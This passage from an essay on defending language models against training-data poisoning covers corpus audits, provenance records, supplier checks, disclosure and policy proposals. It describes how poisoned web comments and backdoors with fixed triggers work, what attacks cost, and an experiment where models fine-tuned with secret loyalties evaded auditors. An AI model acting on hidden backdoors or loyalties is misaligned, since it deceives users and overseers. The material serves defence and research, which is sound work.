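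If the developer had separated comments from articles and kept only one in ten comments, it would probably have discarded the prankster's. If the comment got through, the developer can use its records once a user reports that the chatbot answers in rhyme. It searches its stored corpus for the village's name and finds 200 pages. The records show that most of the passages were comments collected in the same few weeks. They also show which of the company's other models trained on them. If the developer also kept the pages its filters rejected, it can search those for the rest of the campaign.

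### What an audit could consist of

Auditors who read a random sample have almost no chance of finding any of 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion. Searching for a particular kind of harm works much better. *AI Integrity* describes this targeted search as more tractable than general filtering because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small.

For example, suppose 100,000 documents in the corpus contain instructions to download and run a program, and 250 of them are poisoned. A random sample of 4,000 of these documents would contain about 10 poisoned ones, and the chance of missing them all is below 1 in 10,000. Auditors could also group the documents by the web address they mention. The 250 might stand out, since Hu and colleagues' attack needs the same address in every poisoned document. But a search for download instructions would not find gibberish, a biased claim or an instruction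 to write flawed code, so auditors need a separate search for each behaviour they worry about.

Auditors can test the filters too. *AI Integrity* recommends planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters still catch them, mainly to detect sabotage of the filters. The same test estimates recall. If a filter catches all of 3,000 independently chosen samples, auditors can be 95% confident that its recall for that kind of poison is at least 99.9%. The estimate does not cover kinds of poison they did not plant. The developer has to remove the planted samples before training.

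Outsiders rarely see a commercial corpus, which contains copyrighted text, personal information and trade secrets. A company could let auditors run searches on its computers and take away only counts and short extracts. If the company had published a hash of the corpus before training, the auditors could check that they were searching the same corpus.

Access to the training data matters because questioning the finished model may not be enough. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to favour a particular person or group under certain conditions. Auditors who could only question these models failed to distinguish them from ordinary models, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

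#### Suppliers and contractors

Fine-tuning data deserves closer checks than its size suggests, because a single contractor can supply hundreds of poisoned examples at once. The joint guidance advises organisations to require proof of origin and digital signatures for all third-party datasets, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for certification and strict reviews of suppliers.

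A signature shows which supplier sent a dataset, but a dishonest employee's work also carries a valid signature. It would be more useful to record who wrote each example, give some tasks to two unrelated suppliers and compare the results, and limit how much of a dataset any one person can write. A percentage limit would be too loose, since 1% of a 100,000-example dataset would still let one person write 1,000 examples.

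Under the guidance, organisations should also screen all incoming data for malicious and inaccurate material. CPO Magazine objects that this is not really possible at the scale of the web. But a team of five could read a purchased dataset of 50,000 examples in about a month, at one minute per example.

### What developers disclose

Leading developers publish little that would let an outsider judge any of this. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research, says that major developers keep their training processes and the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

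Companies publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes three from 2025 as covering the models' behaviour, capabilities and risks, such as help with making weapons. This information does not show whether a company searched its training data for poison or could trace a poisoned page.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes three levels of protection. At the highest, a company tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the trained model, and prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. At the middle level, it does the last two but does not track the data. At the lowest, it only audits the model. The note's suggestion that frontier companies are now at the lowest level is an informed guess from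 outside. The note is mainly about insiders and hackers who secretly add data, not people who post on the web.

A developer could disclose quite a lot without helping attackers. It could say whether it keeps its training data and for how long, whether it treats comments separately, how it checks suppliers, what share of planted samples its filters caught, and whether it has ever found a deliberate attack.

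### Policy proposals

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise regular attacks on consenting AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on isolated test equipment. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by its third year for frontier developers with large federal contracts.

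They admit they do not know how to run such a test for pretraining. The poison has to survive all later training before anyone can judge the attack, and a successful attack might force the company to start training again. Planting harmless backdoors in real training runs would avoid much of this difficulty.

*AI Integrity* also proposes three levels of voluntary federal security standards, matched to attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and about $1 billion. These levels suit theft and sabotage better than web poisoning, because someone can poison web data by posting comments, without a large budget or access to the company.

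Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings about incidents, with legal protection so that sharing examples of poison does not breach competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs an information-sharing agreement, but they note that it lacks government participation and those legal protections. Their centre would be a partnership, so a company that found a backdoor before release might still not report it. Requiring companies to report such backdoors confidentially would give other developers who use the same sources time to check their data.

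IFP proposes that a new AI Security Office run a $250 million pilot to test how well leading companies' data curation and post-training resist attack. It says TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, addresses the right problem but is too small and does not coordinate closely with frontier companies. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions. That sum would be hard to justify from the evidence on web poisoning alone, but IFP's plan covers tampering at every stage of development.

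Forethought suggests putting about 55% of new research effort into defences for companies that do not track their data, 40% into defences for those that do, and 5% into demonstrating the danger when models can be swapped. It wants researchers to test whether planting ten other triggers in a model and then training them all out also removes an unknown trigger. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a second backdoor often erased the first, which gives some reason to try this.

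### Openness, cost and priorities

Publishing a data pipeline lets both independent researchers and attackers look for weaknesses. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping filters secret and dividing the work so that no employee knows the whole pipeline. It acknowledges that this would slow the work, could make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who understand them.

Part of this conflict has a technical solution. A company can publish one hash for the whole corpus, keep its filters private, and show both to auditors. It should not publish a hash for every document, because an attacker could then check which of their own pages are in the corpus.

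Strict sourcing is easier for a large company, which can license newspapers and hire reviewers, than for a university group, which may have little besides Common Crawl. The choice is hardest for developers working in languages with little text online. Training data in those languages is probably easier to poison, but if forums make up much of what their speakers have written, excluding forums could leave too little to train a good model. Shared, vetted datasets would help both groups, provided that somebody pays for the vetting and that developers who use the datasets keep some independent sources.

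Some of the money for vetting might do more good if spent on deployment controls such as sandboxes and monitoring, which *AI Integrity* calls the least developed of its four approaches. A sandbox probably offers more protection per dollar than another filter for an agent that runs commands, but data quality matters more for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice.

### Which measures hold up if few documents are enough?

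Nobody knows how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a harmful backdoor in a frontier model. The table ranks the measures by how well they would work if a few hundred were enough, and compares this with how well they would work if frontier models proved much harder to poison. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence so far, not on a trial.

| Measure | A few hundred documents are enough | A million documents are necessary |
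|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's actions | Block many harmful commands, whatever the count | Work equally well but matter less |
| Stored data with provenance records | Allow a quick investigation once somebody notices | Work better, with more poison to find |
| Checks on suppliers and contractors | Essential, since one person could supply enough | Still useful, since fine-tuning may take far fewer examples |
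| Removing or down-weighting comments | Raises the cost, but a determined spammer may succeed | Probably stops an attack through comments |
| Targeted search | Finds only what auditors think to look for | Has the same limit, but repetition is easier to spot |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Protect Wikipedia from most timed edits | Matter little, since so many edits would be impossible to hide |
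| Hashes | Stop tampering after collection, and nothing earlier | Have the same effect |
| Random sampling | Almost never finds anything | Has about a one-in-three chance with 4,000 documents |

The measures near the top do not depend on keeping out every poisoned document. Removing 95% of comments multiplies the attacker's work by 20, whether the attack needs 250 comments or a million. To place 250, a spammer would have to post about 128,000 comments, which is feasible for somebody with a network of bots. Placing a million would require posting about 512 million comments and searching 15 billion pages, more than twice what Common Crawl usually collects in a month.

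Storing training data and checking suppliers are the safest investments for a developer who does not want to rely on an estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Both cost little compared with a training run, and they also help with copyright claims, privacy requests and ordinary data errors. Expensive filters built only to catch poison are a riskier investment, because they may miss too much if a few hundred documents are enough and may be unnecessary if an attack takes a million.
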